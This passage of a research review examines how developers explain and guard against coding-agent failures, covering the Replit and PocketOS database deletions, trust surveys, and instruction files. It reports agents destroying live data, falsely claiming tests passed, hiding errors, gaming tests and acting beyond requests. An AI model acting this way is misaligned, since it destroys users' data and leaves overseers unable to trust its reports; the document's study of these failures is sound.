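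Lemkin and Replit drew different lessons. Lemkin told Fortune that all AIs "lie", that this is "as much a feature as a bug", and that he should have challenged the agent's claim about the database. He advised other users to be certain which data an agent can touch, and to accept that their new role is to check its work. Replit gave the agent better access to documentation, improved its recovery tools and began work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. It also separated the development database from the live one, which Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes as the new default.

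Only Replit's change to the documentation depends on a particular theory of why the agent failed. A separate database protects customers' data whether an agent is incompetent, forgetful or disobedient. Lemkin's posts also show that one person can readily combine the two readings. He accused the agent of lying and in the same week called it "a tool, with flaws like every tool".

### PocketOS and the systems around the agent

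Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, explained a similar accident in April 2026 differently. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Crane was using the code editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 when the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups. *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the agent needed only one request to the hosting company, Railway. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours.

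Crane called the model's decision-making "deranged", but TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says he gave more weight to the systems around it. Railway's interface let a single request erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. The access keys had such broad permissions that an agent working on a test version of the product could reach the real one.

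Others explained the failure differently. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blamed the decision to give an agent access to the live system, while Crane emphasises that the keys gave more access than they should have. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent misinterpreted a routine task. These accounts draw largely on what Crane posted, so they add little independent evidence.

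The disagreement is partly about which event needs explaining. Crane's points about permissions and backups explain why one bad decision did so much damage, but not why the agent made it. A developer who accepts his account still can't tell from it whether the model misunderstood the task, disregarded a limit or didn't know what the request would do.

### Do developers call this "alignment"?

Developers seem to rarely use the word "alignment" when they complain about coding agents, though nobody appears to have counted. Lemkin wrote about an agent lying and ignoring orders. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer whom TechTarget asked about the Replit case, said that generative AI "isn't a reliable programming partner" and considered this a problem with the whole generation of technology. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' study said that Copilot, unlike a human co-developer, does not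 pause and ask before a risky step.

Researchers use the word "misalignment" more often than developers do, but in several senses. In Tang and colleagues' study, "developer-agent misalignment" includes ordinary programming errors, whereas some AI safety researchers use "misaligned" mainly for models that might work against people.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. A third had never heard of the "AI alignment problem" or knew it only by name. The respondents had graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, and only about a tenth of the people contacted replied. The result therefore can't be applied directly to ordinary developers, who may know the word "alignment" from news coverage or not at all. Still, it is a reason not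 to assume that a programmer who says "misaligned" means what a safety researcher means.

Field also found that the experts broadly divided into those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who expected future systems to become agents that people might not be able to control. The questions were about advanced future AI, so the answers don't show how anyone would explain why a coding tool skipped a test. Someone can believe that AI will always be a tool and still complain that the AI they use now ignores instructions.

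### Do everyday failures deserve the name?

In his essay, Greenblatt argues that current models are misaligned in a "mundane behavioral sense": they oversell their work, play down problems, stop early while claiming to have finished, and sometimes cheat on very hard tasks. In one case, he had an agent use an existing script to set up some new computers. The script failed with error messages, but the agent reported only that the task was done. When he later asked about the computers, its answer showed that it had detected the failure.

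Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks its main cause is how laboratories reward models on tasks that are hard to grade. On such tasks, as with a test that checks only one case, work that only looks good can earn the same reward as good work. A commenter on LessWrong adds that looking good usually takes less effort, so the model learns to do that.

He thinks the behaviour comes from a mix of habits that were rewarded in training, with no single goal behind them, and he does not claim that the models are plotting. He also concedes that for many of his examples it isn't clear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability.

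Some replies start from that concession. One commenter wrote that the faults "straddle the boundary" between alignment and capabilities, that companies have commercial reasons to fix them, and that the distinction may not be the most useful way to think about them. This is close to Middleton's view that the tools are simply unreliable. If a model overlooks half of a large task because it can't keep track of it, calling it "misaligned" adds little to saying that it isn't good enough yet.

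Another reply challenged Greenblatt's remark that a human colleague who behaved like these models would seem pathologically dishonest. A manager who sees a hundred junior employees each make the same beginner's mistake doesn't conclude they are all pathological. Millions of sessions with one model may be more like many beginners than one repeat offender. The comparison slightly favors the model, because junior employees usually learn from such mistakes.

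In the same discussion, a commenter who works at an AI laboratory accepted much of the essay but wanted it to give more weight to what has not gone wrong. The commenter said that current models are not misaligned in many of the ways safety researchers had expected. The models don't appear to scheme against their overseers or strategically seek power, and they generally admit mistakes when asked. The commenter still did not regard the failures Greenblatt describes as minor, and Greenblatt largely agreed about scheming. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether "misaligned", a word associated with hostile machines, should also cover a model that does sloppy work and describes it too favorably.

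Under the 2021 definition, an agent can be misaligned without having anything like a plan, because the definition doesn't depend on motive. The agent that skipped the tests was misaligned in this sense if it could have repaired the code and understood that the developer wanted a repair. The definition is so broad that it may also cover the agent that misread the "sudo" message, which is a fair reason to prefer a plainer word for slips.

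The two readings imply different patterns of error. If the tools are merely unreliable, some of their errors should make the work sound better than it is and others should make it sound worse. If training has taught them to look successful, most errors should make the work sound better. Greenblatt says he virtually never sees a model volunteer that it may have done a bad job. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that 37.24% of 435 work reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In tests that Jarmak describes, one model submitted finished work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them.

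This evidence somewhat favors Greenblatt's reading but doesn't establish it. A model that can't do a task and doesn't notice its own mistakes would also submit bad work with confidence. Users are more likely to complain when an agent falsely reports success than when it understates what it can do, and agents do make errors that make them look worse, as when one wrongly claimed that it couldn't send email. A fairer test would count both kinds of error on tasks the model is known to be able to do.

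Greenblatt's observations may also be out of date. He estimated a 70% chance that the exact behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks about as hard for the models available then. He was less hopeful about work that is very hard to check. In his experience, the parts of a task that agents skip are typically the tricky ones, where nobody can tell at a glance whether the work was done.

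## How failures affect trust

Many developers use AI tools that they say they distrust. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports that 84% of respondents used AI tools for development or planned to, up from 76% in 2024. Over the same year, the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%.

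Perhaps more people tried the tools, ran into failures and lost trust in them. An annual survey can't confirm this because it doesn't record what happened to each person between surveys. Tang and colleagues' study of session logs can't confirm it either, because it counts lost effort and lost trust together.

### The fall in trust in 2025

In the 2025 survey, 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI tools, and only 3% trusted it highly, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). About a fifth evidently neither trusted nor distrusted it.

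Stack Overflow has published two sets of figures for the decline in trust, both showing a drop of ten or eleven percentage points. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (Stack Overflow, 2025) reports a fall from 40% to 29%, while Rowe (2025), in *Survey*, reports one from 43% to 33%. Neither explains the difference, which may come from counting different groups of respondents.

ADMIN Magazine's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2025) reports that the most common complaint, from 66% of respondents, was about answers that are "almost right, but not quite", and that 45% complained that debugging AI-generated code takes too long. Stack Overflow's own blog post instead gives 45% as the figure for almost-right answers. These answers could include patches that satisfy the tests without fixing the bug, as well as mistakes caused by limited ability, because respondents did not have to say why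 an answer was wrong.

Trust differed more between countries than between years. Among the ten countries with the most respondents, it ranged from 56% in India to 22% in Germany. Developers in both countries can use much the same tools, which presumably fail in similar ways, so the answers must also depend on things like the kind of work people do and local attitudes to AI.

The survey had over 49,000 respondents, but they may not be representative of developers in general. Our World in Data points out that anyone can take part and that Stack Overflow advertises the survey mainly on its own website, blog and email list. Programmers who now ask a chatbot instead of visiting the site are less likely to see the invitation.

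### Why 87% can't be compared with 31%

A year later, trust appeared to have soared. Stack Overflow (2026) announced that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 14,304 people who answered the question had these options:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
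| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% in 2026 is the sum of the four answers that begin with "I trust it", and it includes people who would let an AI tool do only low-risk work. In 2025, respondents instead rated their trust in the tools' accuracy on a scale from high trust to distrust. A developer who expects mistakes and therefore checks every line could have chosen distrust in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind.

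The 31% doesn't match Stack Overflow's published figures for trust in 2025, which are 33% and 29%. Its 2025 press release does contain a figure of 31%, but that is the share who *distrusted* AI tools in 2024. The match may be a coincidence or a mix-up.

The share of respondents with a favourable view of AI tools gives a better idea of how much changed. It fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, then rose slightly to 62% in 2026. It would be odd for trust nearly to triple while opinions of the tools hardly moved, although trust and liking can change independently. The sample also changed, since total responses fell from over 49,000 to 30,903.

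Taken on its own, the 2026 question is more informative than the old one because the answers show that most developers trust the tool only under certain conditions. Half of respondents wanted to be able to check the work, and only about one in fifteen would rely on the tool for important decisions.

### What questions about accuracy leave out

In 1995, the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman divided the reasons for trusting someone into ability, benevolence and integrity. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, explain ability as competence, benevolence as having goals aligned with those of the person who trusts, and integrity as keeping to a clear set of principles. An agent that writes poor database code gives a developer reason to doubt its ability. If it edits a forbidden file or falsely claims to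 have run tests, the developer has reason to doubt its benevolence and integrity more than its ability.

Stack Overflow's 2025 question was about accuracy, so it mainly measured trust in ability. The 2026 question is broader, but it still doesn't separate the reasons for distrust. A developer who insists on checking the output may think the tool makes mistakes or that it misreports its work. Neither question covered whether developers expect an agent to stay within its task or to admit when it hasn't finished.

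In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew well and 61% used it for debugging, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Developers may be reluctant to let an agent act where they can't easily undo the result. But the gap is weak evidence of distrust, because many of them don't run live systems as part of their job and some employers may forbid using AI on them.

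### Ten days with Copilot

Shah and colleagues followed the same 71 students over time, whereas the annual surveys do not track individuals. The students were taking an advanced software engineering course at the University of California, San Diego, in spring 2025, and about half had never used GitHub Copilot. They worked on the source code of a simple editor that comes with Python, which has about 23,500 lines in 128 files.

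The students first filled in a survey about their trust in Copilot, rating each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the rest of the 80-minute class, the instructor explained the basics of how language models work, demonstrated Copilot's features and some of its mistakes, and set a short exercise. The students then repeated the survey. They next used Copilot in a project to add a "Go to Definition" command to the editor, and about ten days later they answered the survey a third time.

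| Statement, shortened | Before the class | After the class | After the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, I trust Copilot | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
| I understand Copilot well enough to know what it will do next time | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I believe its output even when I'm not certain it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |

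Shah and colleagues conclude that students' trust in Copilot increased on average, but the changes in overall trust were not statistically significant. The clearest change was in how well students thought they could predict Copilot, which rose by one point during the class. Their opinion of its output improved significantly during the project. They evidently learned what to expect from the tool, which is different from learning to trust it. Of those whose trust stayed the same during the project, 29% said Copilot had performed as they expected.

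The averages also obscure differences between students. After the class, 49.3% of students said their trust had increased and 16.9% said it had decreased. After the project, the figures were 39.4% and 36.6%. Among the 35 students whose trust had grown during the class, 40% reported losing some during the project. Students may gain trust from a short demonstration and then lose it on a harder task.

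Students whose trust in Copilot changed during the project often cited the correctness of its code. Of those who gained trust, 57% mentioned correct code. Of those who lost trust, 54% mentioned incorrect code and 31% said that Copilot couldn't find the right place in the project. One student had supplied the entire codebase as context and still had to find the file for the menu item by hand. In all three groups, some students concluded that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do the parts it can't. Some distrusted Copilot for this reason, while others seem to have accepted it as part of using the tool.

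Nearly all of these are judgments of ability. None of the common themes concerns a tool disobeying an instruction or giving a false report, perhaps because the features taught in the class mostly offered code and explanations and left the student to use them. The study therefore can't show how alignment failures affect trust. It also had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that an instructor who presents a tool in class may seem to endorse it.

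### Trust in vibe coding

In vibe coding, people build software by talking to a model and read or write little of the code themselves. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025. In *Good Vibrations?*, Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues (2025) analysed 46 Reddit discussions and 88 LinkedIn posts about vibe coding and interviewed 11 people who had tried it.

Researchers concluded that trust determines how much authority a developer gives the tool. Developers who trust it less make the design decisions themselves and hand over only the implementation, while those who trust it more let the model make design decisions too. This second approach is more absorbing because the developer seldom has to stop and check, but more faults go unnoticed.

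Some developers in the study recommended reading the code line by line, but this takes time, and others found that constant reviewing spoiled what they enjoyed about the work. Sometimes reviewing was no longer feasible. After a 400-line program grew to 3,000 lines, one Reddit user wrote, "neither of us can read it anymore". Some people asked a model to audit the code instead, which saves effort but means trusting one model's report about another's work.

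One interviewee, a machine learning engineer, described an agent that reported all the tests had passed except one "which isn't our fault". The engineer knew the tests had worked before the agent started. Yet the same engineer said they let Claude make the first attempt at almost every function they write with one testing framework, because they aren't fluent in it. They evidently rely on a model to write tests but doubt an agent's reports of the results.

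Developers' trust also depended on the project. They were happy to vibe code weekend projects and personal tools, but some would stop once passwords or other people's data were involved. One Reddit user judged each conversation separately, and would "fire" one that had begun to go wrong and start another. Someone who works this way doesn't have a single level of trust in the tool that they could report in a survey.

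Pimenova and colleagues collected their material between May and July 2025 and chose not to count how often each theme came up. Posts on LinkedIn were more positive than those on Reddit, probably because people post on LinkedIn under their own names. The study also doesn't show whether people hand over more work because they trust the tool, or come to trust it because they have handed over work and nothing bad has happened.

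### Willingness to delegate after a failure

Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 experienced users how willing they would be to delegate similar tasks after a failure. Of the 365 ratings, 187 came from participants who had experienced the failure, 114 from those who had not but thought it plausible, and 64 from those who thought it would not happen in their work.

People who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate again. On a five-point scale, they scored 0.87 points higher than those who found the failure plausible and 0.98 points higher than those who found it implausible. They also rated the failure as less severe. Mittal and colleagues relate this to research on risky choices, in which people give more weight to a risk they read about than to one they learn about from experience.

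One participant discarded all of an agent's changes and redid the fix by hand, but rated the failure as only slightly serious and said they were somewhat likely to delegate again. Another had to stop an agent that was overcomplicating a design. They rated this as not at all serious and were extremely likely to delegate again. Both lost work the agent had done, and this hardly affected their ratings.

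There are at least three possible explanations. Participants may have learned to deal with the failure, they may have got used to it, or the developers who minded it most may have stopped using agents before the survey.

Mittal and colleagues favour the explanation that people learn remedies from failures. People who had experienced a failure tended to suggest practical changes, such as clearer instructions and more checking. The participant who redid the fix now spells out the limits of each task and reviews the changes before saving them, instead of trusting the agent's summary. That person is still willing to delegate, but apparently trusts the agent's reports less than before. Willingness to delegate is closer to reliance than to trust, so it can persist after a failure that damages trust. However, the survey asked everyone what changes they had made or would make, which encouraged people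 to name a remedy whether or not it had affected their ratings.

Developers may become habituated to failures. Someone who has seen an agent wander off its task twenty times may be less bothered by the next one without having changed anything. The survey asked whether people had experienced a failure once or twice, several times or many times, but the published analysis combines these answers. Separating them wouldn't be enough to identify habituation, because repeated failures also give people practice at fixing them. A better test would look at people who had met a failure many times and changed nothing. If they also rated it as mild, habituation would be the better explanation.

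Mittal and colleagues recruited people who use agents often, most of them daily. Someone who gave up on agents after losing a week's work would not have qualified. Including such people would have lowered the experienced group's willingness to delegate. The statistical model accounts for some participants being keener than others in general, but it can't make up for the missing answers of people who had already stopped using agents.

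The questions may also have produced part of the difference. People who had experienced a failure rated their most recent one, while the others rated an imagined one after reading a story about it. In one story, an agent edited refund records directly in a database, creating refunds that were never paid. Someone who had never seen anything similar might picture exactly that, while someone with experience might be thinking of a small skipped step. People with experience also had to remember how willing they had been to delegate, whereas the others had to predict it.

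Selection and question design would both exaggerate the effect of experience, so the true effect is probably smaller than 0.87 points and could be zero. A better test would have everyone rate the same incident, or survey the same developers before and after a failure and follow up with those who quit.

Participants were least willing to delegate after an agent bypassed a security control, rating their willingness at 2.14 out of 5 on average. Only five of the 17 people who rated this failure had experienced it, so most were imagining it. But that would explain only about 0.2 of the 0.9-point gap between this failure and the others. Mittal and colleagues excluded failures caused purely by a lack of ability, so their results can't show whether developers more readily forgive a tool that couldn't do the work than one that ignored them.

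### Delegation regret

A user can be satisfied with an agent's work and still wish it hadn't acted. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this "delegation regret". They asked 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. None of the tasks involved programming. The students rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

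| Task | Success | Trust | Want the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been confusing or risky. They felt the least need for the agent to ask first in the assignment check. The researchers had classed that task as having the highest stakes, since a mistake could lead a student to submit the wrong version of graded work, but the agent only gave its opinion, and the student could look at the file before doing anything. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw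 trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, even if the stakes are moderate. They interpret the students' objection to the email as one about integrity, meaning respect for the limits of what a user has authorised, and the quality of the email as a matter of ability.

The evidence for this separation is weaker than the name suggests. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some students may have trusted the agent less because they didn't like what it wrote. All the students did the tasks in the same order. None of the rating questions were about regret, which the researchers inferred from written comments and the wish for approval.

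The students had told the agent to send the email as well as write it, so sending it was not overreach in the usual sense. One student acknowledged giving this instruction but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". The students had given permission and then wanted a second chance to refuse. The scheduling task is a better example of overreach, because the agent saved a file that nobody had asked for, which surprised eight of the 20 students. One complained that the agent "failed to mention" the file. The students still gave the schedule itself an average of 4.30 for success.

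The results may not transfer directly to programming. Pochampally and colleagues note that trust might work differently there because developers can inspect code line by line, and they leave coding tasks for later research. The comparison is closer when a coding agent changes something outside the project's files, such as a customer database. A developer can review a patch before accepting it, but reviewing a command after it has deleted the database doesn't restore the data.

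Surveys that measure trust by accuracy can miss whether developers trust an agent to act unasked. The most popular answer in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which fits code that a developer reviews before using. It doesn't show whether the same developer would let an agent deploy that code unasked. Pochampally and colleagues asked their students to compare the agent with an ordinary chatbot on both capability and risk. Of the 20 students, 14 rated the agent more capable and 18 rated it riskier.

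## Which safeguards developers choose

Developers who keep using an agent after it fails usually change how they work with it. They may add a rule, remove a permission, check more of the agent's work or do part of it themselves. If their explanation of the failure affects which change they make, developers who blame a vague prompt should choose differently from those who think the agent ignored their instructions. Researchers have linked safeguards to kinds of failure, but they know much less about the role of developers' explanations.

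### The main safeguards

| Safeguard | How it acts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer prompts and instruction files | The developer tells the model what is wanted, for one request or for every session | The model following the text |
| Plans approved in advance | The agent proposes its steps, and the developer corrects them before it edits anything | The developer spotting a bad step, and the agent keeping to the plan |
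| Permissions | The harness allows an action, refuses it or asks the developer first | A setting that covers the action |
| Isolated environments | The agent works on a separate machine or in a sandbox, which restricts the files and websites it can reach | Nothing valuable being within reach |
| Version control | The developer restores an earlier saved version of the project | The damage being confined to the project's files |
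| Tests | A program runs the code and compares the result with the right answer | Tests that cover the fault and that the agent has not weakened |
| Reading the changes | The developer reads a diff, which lists the lines the agent added and removed | The developer having time and understanding the code |
| Taking the work back | The developer repairs or writes the code by hand, or never delegates it | The developer's own time and skill |

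Developers can write the same rule as an instruction or as a permission, but the two work differently. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, gives the example of a developer who writes "never run npm publish" in an instruction file, which the model then has to interpret. The command `npm publish` releases a software package to the public. The developer can also add the command to Claude Code's "deny" setting, and the harness will then block it before it runs.

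Many rules in instruction files have no equivalent setting. Claude Code's settings can match commands and file locations, but they can't check whether a commit contains a password. A developer who wants to enforce "never commit secrets" has to add another tool, such as a scanner. Rules that the harness will enforce look the same in an instruction file as rules it won't, and the agent doesn't point out the difference.

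### What people changed after a failure

Mittal and colleagues also collected 365 survey responses about remedies, covering both immediate repairs and longer-term changes. They sorted the longer-term changes into new instructions, new permissions, manual checking and a mixed group of less common remedies.

Among people who had experienced the failure, the most common longer-term remedy was changing the instructions, at 36%. Other remedies depended more on what had gone wrong. People proposed changing permissions after overreach and similar failures, and they checked the agent's work by hand after misrepresentation and specification gaming. Mittal and colleagues take this checking as a sign that these failures damage trust. The result for specification gaming is based on only four people.

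Participants often combined different kinds of safeguards. The participant who redid a fix after an agent overreached combined clearer limits and reviews with an automated check. None of these steps removes the agent's ability to edit other files, even though overreach tended to prompt permission changes.

The participant whose agent overcomplicated a design now tells the agent not to write code until they have agreed on the scope, limits its time and number of attempts, and requires approval before it expands the task. The approval requirement could be an instruction or a permission. Mittal and colleagues count any change to what an agent may do without asking as a permission, but if a developer only writes the requirement in a prompt, they still depend on the model to follow it.

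People who had only imagined a failure proposed permission changes more often than those who had experienced one. The latter group favoured new instructions and manual checking. Mittal and colleagues attribute this difference to experience, but it is also easier to propose a strict permission than to tolerate its interruptions every day.

Part of the difference may come from the kinds of failure participants had experienced and the kinds they imagined. Most had experienced an agent flattering them, which no permission setting prevents, but few had experienced one exposing private information or bypassing a security control. The imagined failures therefore included more of the kind that permissions might prevent. Because the comparison pools all kinds of failure, it doesn't isolate the effect of experience.

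### From explanation to safeguard

These results suggest that developers match the remedy to what they think caused the failure. But developers could choose the same remedies for other reasons.

| What the developer thinks happened | Safeguard that fits | Another reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| The request was unclear | Better instructions | Adding a sentence takes little effort |
| The agent disregarded a limit | Tighter permissions | They can block the action whatever caused it |
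| The agent's report was dishonest | Checking the work by hand | Many developers review code anyway |

Mittal and colleagues used balanced random sampling to assign the kinds of failure, so participants did not pick the ones they had strong views about. This makes it more believable that the kind of failure affected the remedy they chose. But the survey did not ask about causes, so the link from cause to remedy is inferred.

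Developers can explain the same failure differently and still choose the same remedy. One agent mistook a question about a slide's landscape format for a complaint. One developer might blame the wording of the question, and another might think the agent should not have edited anything. Both could reasonably make it ask before its next edit. Similarly, a false progress report calls for a check, whether the agent skipped its tests or ran a test that missed the fault. Replit's separate development database was also a remedy that fit more than one explanation.

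A better test would describe the same failure to several groups of developers, each with a different cause, and compare the safeguards they chose. It should also include failures that happen because the agent lacks the ability to do the job. A developer who decides that the agent can't do a job has little reason to write a stricter rule, and would do better to give it a smaller task or do the work themselves.

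### How experienced developers keep control

Many safeguards are ordinary engineering habits that developers would follow even if they had never seen an agent fail. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 developers and surveyed another 99 between August and October 2025. All had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers watched each of the 13 work for 45 minutes on a task the developer had chosen, then interviewed them.

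Eleven of the 13 participants were doing more than debugging, and all eleven kept control of the design. Most wrote the plan themselves, while the others revised the agent's draft or had the agent polish their own. Two developers had plans of more than 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median across all 13 participants was 1.8 steps per prompt. One developer listed the steps for a new feature, then told the agent to do only the first.

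Nine participants, working within their own expertise, reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, doing less familiar work, did not always read the code. Instead, they watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour, and two of them refused software packages that the agent tried to install. Five of the observed developers tested their code more systematically when they used agents than they otherwise would. Some also used version control to make it easier to return to earlier versions.

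When the code needed correcting, five of the nine careful reviewers sent it back to the agent and four changed it by hand. One of the four said this saved time, because he would not have to explain everything again later. Survey respondents said they had modified the agent's code about half the time. A developer who takes over work from the agent may therefore distrust it, or may find it quicker to type the correction.

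The developers kept control mostly because they wanted correct and readable code, had to meet other people's requirements, or needed to protect confidential information, rather than because of a particular failure. One respondent reviewed everything because "I am responsible for all code and deliverables". These reasons would also apply to an agent that always followed instructions but sometimes made mistakes.

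Bad experiences still mattered to some developers. Eight of the 13 said agents might do more than they were asked, such as creating extra files or rewriting whole sections of code. Two used standing rules to correct an agent's behaviour. But Huang and colleagues did not trace each safeguard to the event that prompted it, so it is unclear whether developers adopted these safeguards because of bad experiences or out of habit.

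Survey respondents also limited the damage by choosing which tasks to delegate to an agent. The researchers counted how many respondents described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable.

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Tedious or repetitive work | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
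| Writing code that needs no checking or changes | 5 | 23 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic or work that needs specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |

Most of these judgments concern ability, since respondents thought agents struggled with complicated work or lacked the knowledge to do it. The last row concerns risk. Even without a theory about why agents fail, a developer might keep high-stakes work from an agent that could probably do it, because the consequences of a mistake would be too serious.

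The respondents were more enthusiastic about AI than most developers. Huang and colleagues recruited them from people active in GitHub projects related to AI, and only 6% of those invited responded. Two researchers were present in the observed sessions, which may have made the developers somewhat more careful. The judgments about complex tasks date from 2025, and current models can handle much larger jobs.

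### Permissions and what products offer

By 2026, many developers required an agent to get approval for some actions. In a late April poll of 1,100 developers and other professionals, reported in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash*, 60% blocked agents from making unapproved changes to their systems, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely by themselves. The poll also found that 68% preferred using a single agent to using several at once.

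These percentages probably describe only people who use agents. Only 59% of respondents used agents at work, so 60% of the whole sample could hardly be blocking them. The figure for blocked changes also combines different practices. Some developers may have written a list of forbidden commands, while others may not have chosen a safeguard at all and just use a product that asks for approval by default.

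Concern about agents fell while their use grew. The share of developers who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents dropped from 57% in the 2025 annual survey to 47% in the poll, and the share for security dropped from 56% to 44%. The two surveys may have reached different people, so these figures give only a rough idea of how opinion changed. Approval settings may make developers less worried, or developers may leave them on because it is easy to do so.

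Developers may also want an enforced limit that the product doesn't offer. Yan searched 481 public CLAUDE.md files for sentences containing words such as "must" or "never". A language model classified 870 of the resulting passages as security rules and compared them with the controls built into Claude Code. Two security practitioners then checked a sample of 180 passages.

Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. A control did not count if the developer had to write code for it or if it would also block many safe actions. In files that a practitioner read in full, the search missed about a third of the security rules, and the percentages apply only to the rules it found.

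A developer who has concluded that an agent disregards written rules may therefore have no built-in permission setting to turn on. Without one, the developer can only write a script, check by hand or add another written rule. If the developer adds a rule, a researcher who sees only the instruction file could easily conclude that the developer blamed the failure on an unclear request.

### What instruction files contain

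Published evidence in late 2025 suggested that instruction files mostly describe the project. For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories and labelled 332 of them by hand. Of the labelled files, 75.9% covered testing, 70.8% covered how to write the code and 68.1% described the software's architecture, while 14.8% covered security.

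The study doesn't show how many files set limits on an agent's conduct, because none of its 16 categories is about limits. The closest category, the agent's role and desired behaviour, appeared in 24.1% of files, but it includes introductions such as "You are an expert in React". Some limits fall under other categories, such as an instruction in one file's testing section never to cancel a test run.

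A later study, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), examined 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of them. It then used language models to split the files into individual statements and classify each one, separating rules from descriptions.

| Content | Share of repositories with these files |
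|---|---|
| At least one rule of any kind | 98.2% |
| A rule about the agent's own behaviour | 79.3% |
| At least one prohibition | 77.8% |
| A rule to verify work before declaring it done | 49.7% |

Fewer than 2% of these projects gave their agents descriptions and references but no rules. On average, rules made up 52.6% of a project's statements, and descriptions made up 29.8%. The best available estimate is that 79.3% of projects set expectations for conduct, though this includes positive instructions as well as limits. The figure for prohibitions is less useful here because prohibitions can include bans on a certain programming style, which are unrelated to overreach or honesty.

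Zarzycki also applied the 16 older categories to these files. After correcting for the model's tendency to assign too many labels, Zarzycki found content on the agent's role and behaviour in about 71% of them, compared with 22% of the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files in the earlier study. The two figures do not measure a trend, because the earlier study drew on less popular projects that already used agents, though a change in practice over the year may explain part of the difference.

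Rules against specification gaming seem much rarer than rules about checking finished work. Of the 2,586 files with rules on writing tests, 4.9% prohibited the agent from skipping, weakening or deleting tests. This may be because developers seldom notice gamed tests, although some of these rules may have been labeled under other topics. The topic labels are fairly unreliable. On a sample of 60 statements, Zarzycki's own reading matched the models' choice of topic only 43% to 50% of the time, compared with 82% to 83% for whether a statement was a rule or a description.

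Some rules depend on the order of events, such as not committing code before running the tests. *FAVA* (2026) examined projects that build AI agents and found rules of this kind in 90% of their repositories. A permission that only allows or forbids commits can't express such a rule, so here too a developer may write an instruction instead.

Developers add rules in response to failures. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 developers who had written rules for AI code editors, and 77.78% said they changed their rules to correct the AI's errors. They usually added a new prohibition and left the existing rules unchanged. Rules therefore accumulate, and a developer may respond to a broken rule by writing another one.

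The reasons for actual changes differ from the survey answers. Across 1,540 rule changes in 83 projects, the most common reasons were to expand the context given to the AI (29.17%) and to enrich it (26.59%). The two results can both be right, because the survey let people choose several reasons, and a developer who adds a missing fact about the project may be correcting an error without mentioning it in the commit. Developers may also remember errors better than routine updates.

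Instruction files rarely include the reason for a rule. Zarzycki found that 74.0% of directives had no stated reason, and only 10.8% of projects cited an incident or other evidence anywhere in their instructions. About a third of the sets of instructions showed signs of a generator, contained text inserted by a tool, shared paragraphs with other projects, or had a first version that an AI tool helped commit. Someone who finds "never edit the tests" in such a file usually can't tell whether its author caught an agent cheating or copied the line from another project.

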